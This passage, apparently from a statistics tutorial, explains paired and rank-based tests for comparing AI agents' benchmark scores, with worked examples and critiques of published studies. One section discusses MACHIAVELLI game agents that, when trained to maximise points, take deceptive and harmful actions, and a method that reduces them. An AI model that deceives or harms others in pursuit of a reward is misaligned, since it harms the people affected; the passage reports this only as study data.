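With few environments, even this limited influence can decide whether the result is significant. With ten environments, the smaller rank sum must be 8 or less for significance at the 5% level, and a single loss with rank 10 already exceeds that. If an agent wins in every environment but one, and that loss is the largest difference, it needs at least 12 environments for a significant result, because p is 0.054 with 11 and 0.034 with 12.

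The last row of the table gives the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which goes with the signed-rank test. It is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. Ten differences give 55 averages, and the 95% interval runs from the ninth smallest to the ninth largest. For C, the estimate of 4.5 is close to the typical gain, but the interval extends down to −11. Even with a rank-based method, ten environments are too few to rule out frequent collapses.

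Which test is more appropriate depends on whether a rare disaster should count in full. If the agent will control a warehouse and the score is the value of goods delivered, a loss of 30 points cancels six gains of 5 points, so the mean is the right quantity to test and the paired t-test is more appropriate. If the question is whether C usually does better than A, the signed-rank test is the closer match. Ranks also reduce the influence of a large difference that may be due to a simulator fault, although checking the logs for environment 8 would be better. In this example, neither test gives a significant result for C.

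### Independence and symmetry

Both tests require the differences to be independent, which they are not when several pairs of agents share a task. In the virtual-laboratory study, Cai and colleagues also measured how much agents' data analysis improved when the agents received clean data instead of taking their own measurements. Nine agent configurations attempted 37 tasks under both conditions, giving 333 differences. The team averaged the nine differences for each task and ran its main signed-rank test on the 37 averages, using the 333 separate differences only as a secondary check.

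The paired t-test also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, though this matters less as the number of environments grows. The signed-rank test instead assumes that they are symmetrically distributed. According to the documentation for the Python library SciPy, its null hypothesis is that the distribution of the differences is symmetric about zero. This is true if the two agents are interchangeable, because swapping their names would then reverse the sign of every difference without changing how likely any result is.

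The signed-rank test can reject its null hypothesis even when the median difference is zero, although researchers often call it a test of the median difference. Cai and colleagues describe their null hypothesis as a median difference of zero, and the worked example in SciPy's documentation uses the same interpretation. When the median is zero, positive and negative differences are equally common but can differ in size. Suppose one agent loses to the other by up to 1 point in half of the environments and wins by up to 10 points in the other half. The median difference is zero, but the gains get most of the high ranks, so the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis if the experiment is large enough.

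A significant signed-rank result also doesn't show that the mean difference is positive. Suppose C had lost environment 8 by 45 points instead of 30, and the same ten differences had recurred in ten more environments. C would have 18 modest gains and two losses of 45 points, and its average lead over A would be zero. The signed-rank test would still favour C, with p of about 0.01.

Skewed differences are a poor reason to switch from the t-test to the signed-rank test if the claim is about averages. Cai and colleagues chose the signed-rank test because their scores were bounded and heavily skewed. But skewed scores can still produce fairly symmetric differences when the two agents' score distributions have similar shapes, so a plot of the differences is more useful than a plot of each agent's scores.

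### Comparable differences

Demšar's objection to averaging scores across environments also applies to the paired t-test, because a mean difference is meaningful only if a point represents roughly the same difference in performance in every environment. He calls this condition commensurability.

The signed-rank test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Demšar describes the test as assuming commensurability "only qualitatively", meaning that larger differences count for more but their exact sizes don't matter. Unlike the Friedman test, which ranks agents within each environment, the signed-rank test ranks differences across environments. If two agents' scores differ by thousands of points in five games and by tens in five others, the five games with the larger differences always take ranks 6 to 10, which make up 40 of the 55 rank points.

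One remedy is to divide each difference by the two agents' average score in that environment:

relative difference = (B − A) / [(A + B)/2]

In the running example, B's 3-point lead in environment 1 becomes its largest relative difference, 22%, while its 10-point lead in environment 10 becomes 11%. The conclusion about B hardly changes, since *t* falls from 4.93 to 4.51 and the signed-rank p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.006. The conclusion about C stays the same, although *t* rises from 0.42 to 0.73.

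Researchers who rescale the scores still have to judge which improvements count as equal. Relative differences give more weight to hard environments, where scores are low, and they make little sense when scores can be negative or close to zero. They also depend on how the researcher expresses the result. A rise in success rate from 98% to 99% is a relative gain of about 1%, but the same change halves the failure rate.

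Averaging the ratios of two agents' scores can also make either agent look better, depending on which score is the denominator. If B scores twice as high as A in one environment and half as high in another, the ratios of B's score to A's average 1.25, which makes B look 25% better. Dividing A's scores by B's instead gives the same average and makes A look 25% better. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this contradiction, because the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 sum to zero. When no common scale can be justified, a sign test is safer, since it uses only the direction of each difference.

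### Zeros and ties

The exact calculation for B and C was simple because no two differences had the same size and none was zero. Real scores often produce both tied and zero differences, especially when each score is a success rate over a few runs.

Differences of equal size share an average rank, as tied scores do in the Kruskal-Wallis test. In the comparison of C with B, C leads by 1 point in four environments, so each difference gets rank 2.5, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The p-value can still be exact if the calculation counts sign patterns for the shared ranks. Here W+ is 23.5, W− is 31.5 and p is 0.71.

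Zero differences are harder to handle because they have no sign. Wilcoxon's method drops them before ranking. Course notes from the University of Minnesota reach the same result by giving zeros a rank of zero, so they add nothing to either rank sum. In 1959, John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences, starting from 1, and then discarding the zeros' ranks. Demšar ranks the zeros and splits their ranks equally between the two sums, ignoring one zero if there is an odd number of them.

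If C had tied with A in environments 3 and 6, where it actually led by 1 and 2 points, the three methods would give different results.

| Method | Ranks of the other eight differences | W+ and W− | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the zeros | 1 to 8 | 28 and 8 | 0.20 |
| Pratt | 3 to 10 | 42 and 10 | 0.12 |
| Split the zeros' ranks | 3 to 10 | 43.5 and 11.5 | 0.11 to 0.13 |

The last row gives a range because standard tables list only whole rank sums. SciPy's documentation describes Pratt's method as more conservative than dropping zeros, but here it gives the smaller p-value. Pratt's method raises all the remaining ranks by the same amount, which makes them proportionally closer and gives C's large loss less relative weight. When an agent's losses are smaller than its gains, Pratt's method tends to give the larger p-value.

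William Conover compared the two methods in *On Methods of Handling Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test* (1973) and found that each does better in some situations. GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, points out that the better choice depends on a distribution the researcher doesn't know, and that one zero difference in 200 pairs hardly matters.

Splitting can give a very different answer when most differences are zero. If one agent wins six tasks and ties the other 94, dropping the zeros and Pratt's method both give p = 0.031, but splitting gives about 0.3. The first two methods test only the direction of the differences that occurred, while splitting treats every tie as evidence that the agents are equal. A claim about which agent is better depends on the direction, so dropping the zeros or using Pratt's method makes more sense. The number of ties then belongs in the description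 of how large the advantage is.

Common programs have different defaults, so the same scores can give different p-values.

- SciPy drops zeros and offers the other two methods as options. It calculates exact p-values for up to 50 differences if there are no zeros or ties. Otherwise it does so for up to 13 differences and uses a normal approximation for more.
- R, a free statistics language, has changed its approach. R Project (2025) announced exact p-values for tied data, where R had previously used a normal approximation. According to R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* (2026), R follows Pratt in exact p-values from version 4.6.0 and in approximate ones from version 4.7.0.
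- JMP, a commercial statistics program, uses Pratt's method, with exact p-values for up to 20 differences and an approximation based on Student's t distribution for more.

With the two zeros in the example above, SciPy's default method gives p = 0.20 and the method in R 4.6.0 gives 0.12.

Computer rounding can also break ties. In binary arithmetic, 0.825 − 0.775 and 0.375 − 0.325 differ by a tiny amount, although both should equal 0.05. In a four-pair example in SciPy's documentation, this kind of error changes a one-sided p-value from 0.50 to 0.5625. In May 2026, the R Project (2026) announced that R would by default use seven digits when ranking, so that nearly equal values count as ties. Rounding the differences before the test is a simple precaution in any program. When success rates are based on equal numbers of runs, subtracting the numbers of successes instead avoids the problem entirely.

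Demšar advises against rounding scores to one or two decimals before a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because the extra ties reduce the test's power.

### The sign test

B and C each beat A in nine of ten environments, so the sign test gave p = 0.021 for both comparisons. The test assumes that the environments are independent, but not that the differences are symmetric or that the environments share a scale.

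The signed-rank and sign tests discard some of the information in the differences. In large experiments with normally distributed differences, the signed-rank test therefore needs about 5% more environments than the paired t-test for the same power, and the sign test needs about 57% more.

Demšar's comparison of a decision-tree program before and after tuning one setting shows how the tests differ. The tuned version did better on 10 of 14 data sets, worse on two and equally well on two. The paired t-test gives t(13) = 2.85 and p ≈ 0.014. With the signed-rank test, Demšar obtained rank sums of 93 and 12. The smaller sum is significant at the 5% level if it is 21 or less, so 12 is well within the limit. All three ways of handling the two zero differences give a signed-rank p below 0.01.

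The sign test result is less clear. Demšar splits the two ties, which gives 11 wins out of 14, and calls this significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. His table of critical values appears to use a normal approximation, since it also lists five wins out of five as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.0625. Dropping the two ties gives ten wins out of 12 and p = 0.039. The sign test is therefore weak evidence either way here, because its significance depends on how the ties are counted.

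Some researchers count a win only if the difference is significant within that environment. Demšar rejects this rule with a thought experiment in which one algorithm beats another on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Luck could easily explain any one of those wins, but not all 1,000. The rule is especially likely to miss real differences when each environment has few runs. When Cai and colleagues tested the effect of more reasoning effort separately on each task, with five trials per setting, only one of 74 tests gave p < 0.05. Averaging the trials and testing across tasks used all the results, including the many small differences that the single-task tests could not detect.

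### Pass-or-fail outcomes: McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the sign test applied to pass-or-fail scores, where every difference between the two agents is 1, 0 or −1. The comparison of coding systems used it after Cochran's Q.

For SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, the outcomes on the 80 tasks fall into four groups.

| | SWE-agent solved | SWE-agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent solved | 44 | 3 |
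| mini-SWE-agent failed | 17 | 16 |

The exact p-value of 0.0026 comes from the 20 tasks with different outcomes. If the systems were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that a given system wins three or fewer is 1,351/2²⁰, and doubling this gives the two-sided p-value. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, a common approximation for larger samples is

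χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

with one degree of freedom. Here χ² is 14²/20 = 9.8 and p is 0.0017.

A test for two independent proportions, comparing 61/80 with 47/80, would give p of about 0.018 because it doesn't account for both systems having attempted the same tasks. An exact signed-rank test that drops zero differences gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar's test, since all the remaining differences have the same size and so share the same rank.

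McNemar's test has the same minimum p-values as the other exact tests of paired differences, but its minimum depends on the number of tasks on which the two agents' outcomes differ. If the outcomes differ on only five tasks, the result cannot be significant at the 5% level, even if both agents attempted 300 tasks.

### Twelve comparisons of a system that rewinds

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the signed-rank test to evaluate a tool that lets a language-model agent return to an earlier point in its work. AgentRewind restores the files and the conversation from that point and adds a note about what went wrong. They tested it on MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 long engineering tasks, each with an ordered checklist of requirements.

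The team compared AgentRewind with three alternatives: continuing from the current state after a failed submission, restarting from the beginning with notes on earlier failures, and continuing while a second model blocked actions it judged unsafe. The team ran each method three times on every task with each model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

Zhuang and colleagues used the task as the unit of analysis, averaging the runs for each task before pairing the methods. They ran 12 two-sided tests, one for each combination of three alternatives, two models and two measures (task success and progress through the checklist), and 11 were significant after Holm's correction. The results for task success were as follows.

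| Model | AgentRewind compared with | Lead (percentage points) | Tasks with a difference | Rank-biserial *r* | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Continuing | 25.6 | 35 | 0.89 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 | Restarting | 9.8 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 | Safety review | 53.7 | 54 | 1.00 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Continuing | 17.5 | 39 | 0.70 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Restarting | 8.1 | 30 | 0.34 | 0.102 |
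| GPT-5.4 mini | Safety review | 15.0 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.007 |

The rank-biserial correlation is an effect size for the signed-rank test:

*r* = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

It is 1 if every non-zero difference favours one agent and 0 if the rank sums are equal. In the running example it is 0.96 for B against A and 0.64 for C against A.

The correlation measures how consistently the differences favour one agent, but only weakly reflects their size. An agent that gains a tenth of a point in every environment has *r* = 1. Dropping ties makes *r* an even poorer guide to the practical advantage. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind led restarting by 9.8 points and *r* was 0.57, but that correlation covers only the 23 tasks with a difference and leaves out 59 ties. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind had a larger lead of 15 points over safety review, but *r* was slightly lower at 0.54.

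Zero differences and ties are unavoidable in this design. Three runs per task allow only four success rates (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so every non-zero difference is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in absolute value. More runs per task would give a finer measure of the differences between the methods.

Only one of the 12 tests was not significant, the comparison of task success between AgentRewind and restarting with GPT-5.4 mini. It would not have been significant without a correction either. Holm's method leaves the largest p-value in a set unchanged unless another corrected p-value is larger, and all the others were far smaller. With the same model, AgentRewind did make significantly more progress through the checklist than restarting (p = 0.007).

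As a sensitivity check, Zhuang and colleagues paired individual runs instead of task averages. All 12 comparisons were then significant, with no uncorrected p-value above 0.0086. They also applied McNemar's test to the pooled runs. In the comparison with continuing on GPT-5.4, AgentRewind succeeded in 69 runs where continuing failed, and failed in six where continuing succeeded. Both checks are flawed because they count up to three runs of the same task as separate evidence. All three runs had the same outcome in 75% of the combinations of task, method and model, so the repeated runs were far from independent. The analysis of task averages deserves more weight, and it supports nearly all the same conclusions.

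The evidence is weaker outside MettleBench. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind succeeded on 83.1% of the 89 tasks and continuing succeeded on 78.7%, which correspond to 74 and 70 tasks. Zhuang and colleagues report no test for this comparison. If each method attempted each task once, the most favourable case for AgentRewind is that it solved the same 70 tasks and four more, which would give p = 0.125 on McNemar's test.

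## Judging whether non-normal scores matter

The t-tests and ANOVA assume normally distributed errors when they calculate exact p-values. Agents' scores often aren't normal, so many researchers test the scores for normality and switch to a rank-based test if the scores fail. This often means checking the wrong numbers, because the assumption is about the errors rather than the raw scores. It also makes the choice between comparing averages and comparing ranks depend on the data.

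### What has to be roughly normal

One-way ANOVA and Welch's tests assume normal residuals, where a residual is a score minus its agent's mean. No mean-based test requires the raw scores to be normal. Pooled raw scores can look far from normal just because the agents differ. If one agent scores around 20 and another around 80, the pooled scores have two peaks even when each agent's scores are normal.

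For the paired t-test, the normality assumption applies to the paired differences. For repeated-measures ANOVA, it applies to what remains of each score after subtracting the effects of the agent and the environment.

The normality assumption matters less in larger experiments, because the average of many independent values is approximately normal even if the values are not. The number of values needed depends on how skewed they are. For example, the paired differences might follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and one long tail, shifted so that its mean is zero. A paired t-test at the 5% level would then have a false positive rate of about 10% with ten environments and about 7% with 30.

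Skewness affects the t-test much less when both agents' scores share it, because it largely cancels in the difference. The test is less reliable when only one agent fails.

### Why agents' scores are skewed, bounded or two-peaked

Rare failures are a common cause of skewness. About 5% of DQN's runs on PuddleWorld fail badly, and Patterson and colleagues examined a set of ten runs that happened to include no failures. Its average was too high and its spread too small, and four of the confidence intervals they calculated from it missed the true mean, estimated from 250 runs. An interval based on the Bernstein inequality, which makes minimal assumptions about the distribution, contained the true mean but covered most of the possible range. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with the Bernstein interval, compared with 30 with a bootstrap interval.

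They found that 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval in this example. That seems optimistic as a general guide, since 20 runs would include no failures 36% of the time, and 30 runs would include none 21% of the time.

DQN had rare, catastrophic failures in almost every environment tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site and lost points until the episode timed out. In Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode.

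Scores can also have two peaks if each training run settles into one of two strategies. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, most scored around −450 and a smaller group scored around −250. The average was about −425, which is typical of neither group.

Success rates are bounded, so they become skewed near 0% and 100%. An agent that succeeds in 98% of attempts will have a perfect score in two thirds of all sets of 20 runs and a lower score in the rest. Time limits also bound scores. Patterson and colleagues ran an algorithm called EQRC on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. The shorter limits made its average look better and its runs look more alike, because they capped how many points a stuck agent could lose.

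### Quantile plots and the Shapiro-Wilk test

A quantile plot plots the sorted data against the values expected from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. If the data are roughly normal, the points lie close to a straight line. Skewed data form a curve, and an outlier lies far from the line at one end. These are the sorted differences from the running example and the values expected under normality.

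| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Expected | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| C − A | −30 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Expected | −16.0 | −9.9 | −6.0 | −2.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 19.0 |

The differences between B and A are all within about one point of their expected values. For C and A, the lowest difference is 14 points below its expected value and the second lowest is 11 points above.

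The Shapiro-Wilk test turns this comparison into a number. With *x*₍ᵢ₎ for the *i*th smallest value, the statistic is

W = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

The weights *a*ᵢ come from the values expected under normality, and W is approximately the squared correlation between the two axes of the quantile plot. W is close to 1 for normal data, and a low value is evidence against normality.

For ten values, the weights pair off, so the calculation uses the gap between the largest and smallest values, then the gap between the next two, and so on. For B and A, the five gaps are 11, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the weighted sum is

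0.5739 × 11 + 0.3291 × 7 + 0.2141 × 5 + 0.1224 × 3 + 0.0399 × 1 = 10.09

Its square is 101.9, and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 104.1, so W = 101.9/104.1 = 0.979. For C and A, the first gap is 39 and the others are unchanged, so the sum is 26.16. The squared deviations add up to 1,162.5, which gives W = 0.589. With ten values, the test rejects normality at the 5% level if W is below 0.842. It therefore rejects normality for C and A (p < 0.0001) but not for B and A (p ≈ 0.96).

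Checking the raw scores would not have revealed the problem. Agent A's ten scores give W = 0.975 and agent C's give W = 0.965, so both sets pass the normality test easily. C's score of 43 in environment 8 is ordinary for C, whose other scores range from 16 to 98, and stands out only when compared with A's 73.

For an ANOVA, the same test applies to the residuals. The 15 residuals of agents J, K and L give W = 0.915, above the critical value of 0.881 for 15 values.

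### Weak in small samples, strict in large ones

With ten values from an exponential distribution, the Shapiro-Wilk test rejects normality a little less than half the time. With 20 values, it does so about five times in six. The test is therefore least likely to detect skewness in small experiments, where skewness does the most harm to a t-test.

It also cannot detect a failure that isn't in the data. Without environment 8, C's nine differences would give W = 0.972, and nothing would suggest that C ever collapses.

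As a more extreme example, suppose that a new agent gains about 1 point in 95% of environments and loses 19 points in the other 5%, so its average gain is zero. A sample of ten environments contains no losses 60% of the time. The ten differences are then all small gains, which nearly always pass the Shapiro-Wilk test, and the paired t-test gives a highly significant result, so its false positive rate would be about 60%. The signed-rank test would reject the null hypothesis just as often, but it would be right to treat that result as evidence that the new agent usually wins.

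Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 10,000 scores, a skewness of only 0.1 is about four standard errors from zero, so a normality test will usually detect it. But an asymmetry this slight wouldn't be noticeable in a plot, and its effect on a t-test with that many scores is negligible.

The p-value from a normality test therefore depends heavily on the size of the experiment and is a poor guide to whether a t-test would be accurate. A quantile plot is more useful because it shows how the scores depart from normality and by how much.

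### Testing for normality before choosing a test

Many guides still recommend running the Shapiro-Wilk test first. *The choice of statistical methods for comparisons of dosimetric data in radiotherapy* states that researchers must use non-parametric tests, such as rank-based ones, if their data violate the assumptions of parametric tests, such as the t-test. In machine learning, *A Novel Hybrid Classification Model of Genetic Algorithms, Modified k-Nearest Neighbor* used the Shapiro-Wilk test as a preliminary check when comparing algorithms run from random seeds.

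Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated this two-stage procedure for two independent groups of equal size. They drew both groups from the same distribution, so every significant result was a false positive. If the data passed the Shapiro-Wilk test, they compared the groups with a t-test, and otherwise with a Mann-Whitney test. The table gives the false positive rates for 30 observations per group, with the Shapiro-Wilk test applied at the 5% level to the residuals of both groups together.

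| Distribution | t-test after passing | Mann-Whitney after failing | Whole procedure | t-test without a preliminary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 61.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Uniform | 13.3% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Normal | 5.1% | 7.1% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The 61.1% error rate applies only to exponential samples that happened to look normal. The t-test does so badly on these samples because they are unrepresentative of the distribution they came from. They are also very rare, because the Shapiro-Wilk test almost always detects an exponential distribution from 60 residuals. The error rate of the whole procedure therefore stayed close to 5%, ranging from 4.7% to 5.6% across all the conditions that Rochon and colleagues tried.

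They conclude that preliminary testing is formally incorrect but seems to do little harm in practice, and that it is at worst unnecessary. The last column of the table supports this, since the t-test alone did just as well.

The preliminary test can also reduce power. Rochon and colleagues drew two groups from exponential distributions with means of 1 and 0.5. With 30 observations per group, the t-test detected the difference 72% of the time, but the two-stage procedure detected it only 61% of the time because it nearly always switched to the Mann-Whitney test. The Mann-Whitney test can be more powerful with other skewed data. When Colas and colleagues shifted a skewed distribution by half a standard deviation without changing its shape, it detected the difference 63% of the time with 20 runs per algorithm, compared with 40% for the t-test. Which test is more powerful depends on how the agents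 differ, which a normality test does not measure.

The reassuring error rates also depend on both groups coming from the same distribution, which is often not the case when comparing agents. In the runs that measured false positives, the shared distribution made the groups' means and average ranks equal. The null hypothesis was therefore true for both the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test, and it hardly mattered which one the procedure selected. The choice can matter when one agent is steady and another occasionally collapses, because their means can be equal while one of them usually wins.

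Agent C's differences from A, for example, fail the Shapiro-Wilk test because of the 30-point loss, so the two-stage rule selects the signed-rank test and the p-value falls from 0.69 with the t-test to 0.084. If C had lost by only 10 points, the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W would have been 0.82, just below the critical value, and the rule would have made the same choice. With a loss of 8 points, W would have been 0.86 and the rule would have selected the t-test. The rule therefore stops counting the full size of a loss once it is large enough to cause concern, because the signed-rank test uses only the loss's rank.

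### Three studies that tested for normality first

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried to make game-playing agents less harmful without retraining them. The agents played text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels each possible action for harms such as deception and killing. The team first trained an agent to maximise its points in each game. They then used separate models to identify harmful actions and made the agent less likely to choose them. Agents using a milder and a stronger version of this method played the same ten games as the original agents.

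The game is the unit of analysis, and the scores are matched. The paper reports testing normality with the Shapiro-Wilk test and using the signed-rank test for variables that were not normally distributed. It does not state whether the team tested the differences or the raw scores for normality, or which test it used for the other variables. The reductions were significant for most of the 15 measures of harm and power-seeking.

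This result almost certainly depended on the choice of test. Scores are percentages of a random agent's average. On killing, the original agents averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across games, and the stronger version averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 31. The standard deviation of the paired differences must be at least 190 − 31 = 159, so the standard error is at least 50 and *t* is at most 2.2, below the critical value of 2.26 for ten games. The same calculation shows that a paired t-test could not have been significant at the 5% level on any of the 15 measures for the milder version, or on more than two for the stronger one.

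For mostly positive scores, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that the original agents were extremely harmful in a few games. Those games dominate the averages and make them very uncertain. The signed-rank results are good evidence that the method usually reduces harm, and Mujtaba and colleagues had reasonable grounds for using ranks. But in their conclusion they also emphasise an average reduction of 62 points in ethical violations, and a signed-rank test is weak evidence for a claim about an average.

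*A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026), the second study, had far more data. It tested all 36 combinations of three language models, three ways of formatting messages between agents, and four software frameworks on the same 300 web tasks, such as finding hotel deals for particular dates. Another language model graded each attempt from 0 to 1. The Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality for every measure (p < 0.001), so de Santana and Cortiz used the Kruskal-Wallis test followed by Dunn's test.

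Rejection of normality was practically inevitable with up to 10,800 bounded scores per measure, and it has little bearing on whether a comparison of means would be accurate. The more serious problem is that the Kruskal-Wallis test treats the scores as independent even though they are matched by task. Each language model has 3,600 scores from only 300 tasks, with 12 attempts at each task. Ignoring the difficulty of the tasks makes the test less sensitive, but counting a model's repeated attempts at a task as separate evidence can produce false positives if some tasks particularly suit that model. It isn't clear which error is larger.

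Averaging each model's 12 scores per task would leave 300 matched scores per model, enough for either repeated-measures ANOVA or the Friedman test. The main differences would probably remain significant. But the H of 6,039.33 that de Santana and Cortiz report for the effect of the framework on task completion is not credible. It would mean the framework explained 56% of the variation in ranks, although the frameworks' average scores differ by less than 0.1. The same number appears in the paper as the best framework's mean rank, so the reported H is probably a copying error.

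In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024), people learned to play a waiter in a cooperative restaurant game. One group practised with a human chef, one with an AI chef that imitated human players, and one with an AI chef that followed programmed rules. A fourth group had no practice. Each person belonged to only one group, so the scores are independent and the right choice was between one-way ANOVA and the Kruskal-Wallis test.

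The plan was to use ANOVA if a measure passed both the Shapiro-Wilk test and Bartlett's test for equal variances, and the Kruskal-Wallis test otherwise. All eight measures passed both tests. Tips earned during practice came closest to failing, with a Shapiro-Wilk p-value of 0.058.

The paper gives only one Shapiro-Wilk p-value per measure and says the test examined the values of the measure, which suggests that Chang and colleagues pooled the raw values from all groups. If so, the low p-value may result from the training effect. Tips differed greatly between the three groups that practised (F(2,22) = 55.02), and the choice of partner accounted for 83% of the variation. Pooling groups with such different averages can easily produce a distribution that doesn't look normal. With a slightly larger effect, the measure might have failed the check and triggered a switch to ranks, even if the residuals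 were normal.

With 25 to 33 trainees per analysis, passing the check is also weak evidence of normality. Bartlett's test itself assumes normality, so it can reject equal variances just because the scores are not normal. Switching to a Kruskal-Wallis test would probably not have changed the overall result for tips, because trainees who practised with the imitating AI chef earned far less than the other two groups.

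### What happens when the shapes differ

Colas and colleagues simulated comparisons between two algorithms whose scores followed different shapes: a normal distribution, a skewed log-normal distribution, and one with two equal peaks. They took two more distributions from real learning algorithms by running soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3) 192 times each on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot.

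To measure false positives, they drew a sample from each of two distributions with the same centre, applied each test at the 5% level and repeated this 1,000 times. The centre was the mean for the t-test, Welch's test, and the bootstrap and permutation tests, and the median for the Mann-Whitney test and a t-test on ranks.

The t-test and Welch's test were the most robust. Their false positive rates were close to 5% when both samples came from the same normal or two-peaked distribution, except in very small samples. The rates rose to about 7% for two skewed distributions with different spreads, and to about 10% when a normal distribution was compared with a skewed one with twice the spread. The 10% rate did not fall with more runs. Welch's rate was always slightly below the ordinary t-test's.

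The Mann-Whitney test did worse when the shapes differed. Comparing a skewed distribution with a symmetric one produced very high false positive rates, which kept rising as the samples grew. Comparing two-peaked distributions with different spreads produced false positive rates above 10% at every sample size.

These rejections are errors only if the claim is about medians. Suppose one agent's scores follow a common form of the log-normal distribution and another's are normal, with equal medians and equal spreads. The agent with log-normal scores wins about 56% of random pairings, so the Mann-Whitney test is detecting a real difference. If the means are equal instead of the medians, that agent wins only about 46% of pairings, and the test favours the other agent. This is a strong argument against switching to a rank test merely because one agent's scores are skewed, since the rank test can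 favour either agent when the means are equal.

The choice of test mattered much less for the real algorithms. Their standard deviations differed by only 15%, and after Colas and colleagues aligned the centres, only the t-test on ranks showed a small increase in false positives. This suggests that the most extreme simulated cases may be uncommon, although one pair of algorithms in one environment is limited evidence.

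Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, with a stricter significance level such as 1% when normality is in doubt. This sensibly guards against a false positive rate of 7 or 10%. It would not help with the agent that gains 1 point in most environments and loses 19 in a few, because a sample of ten environments that all show small gains gives a p-value far below 1%.

### Bootstrap tests, permutation tests and rescaling

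The bootstrap avoids assuming a normal distribution by treating the sample as if it were the whole population. Given ten score differences between two matched agents, it draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of those means form a confidence interval for the mean difference.

With few observations, this simple version of the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. For B's lead over A, the bootstrap interval runs from about 3.3 to 7.3, while the t interval runs from 2.9 to 7.7. Unlike the t distribution, resampling doesn't allow for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only ten values. Even with perfectly normal differences, a bootstrap test on ten pairs would have a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

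The bootstrap interval for C and A runs from about −6 to 6. Environment 8 is missing from 35% of the resamples and appears two or more times in 26%, so the result depends heavily on how often that one environment is drawn.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, while Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm. Colas and colleagues have the better case for small experiments, because the bootstrap produced too many false positives even when both samples came from the same normal distribution.

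A permutation test calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the agents' names were interchangeable. For independent runs, it redistributes the scores between the agents in every possible way, or in a large random sample of those ways. For matched scores, it reverses the signs of the differences, as the signed-rank test does, but uses their sizes instead of their ranks.

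The differences between B and A have sizes 1 to 10, the same as their ranks, so the permutation test gives the same p-value as the signed-rank test, 4/1,024 or about 0.004. For C and A, 842 of the 1,024 sign patterns give an average at least 1.5 points from zero, so p ≈ 0.82. The permutation test uses the full size of the 30-point loss, and its p-value is close to the t-test's.

A correct permutation test has no excess of false positives when the agents are interchangeable, even in tiny samples, though it may have no power to detect a real difference. Colas and colleagues warn against using permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per algorithm, but the problem probably lies in their implementation. Two agents with two runs each allow only six ways of dividing the scores, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1/3 and an exact test can never be significant at the 5% level. Theirs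 rejected the null hypothesis about 30% of the time, probably because their program failed to count rearrangements that tied with the observed result.

A permutation test assumes that the agents are interchangeable, which requires their scores to have the same distribution, not just the same mean. It therefore doesn't correct for unequal shapes, and for the agent with rare 19-point losses it would give misleading results as often as the t-test.

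Rescaling is useful when differences between agents are proportional. If a new agent tends to halve the number of harmful actions, the raw difference is large in games with many harmful actions and small in games with few, but the difference in logarithms is about the same in all of them. A test on the logarithms concerns the typical ratio between the agents, so the researcher should report a percentage reduction rather than a number of points. Logarithms would have been a natural choice for the MACHIAVELLI scores, provided none of them was zero.

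Rescaling of this kind doesn't remove a second peak or a cluster of perfect scores, and it may still leave an outlier. After a log transformation, the differences between C and A still give W = 0.70, well below the critical value.

### Choosing in advance

The researcher should choose the test based on the claim, the study design and earlier data. Pilot runs, or published runs of similar agents in the same environments, can show whether failures are common and whether the agents' score distributions have similar shapes. The researcher should not use data from the main experiment to choose between comparing means and comparing ranks.

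| Claim | Matched scores | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has a higher average | Paired t-test | Welch's t-test |
| One agent usually scores higher | Signed-rank test, or sign test if the differences are likely to be skewed | Mann-Whitney test |

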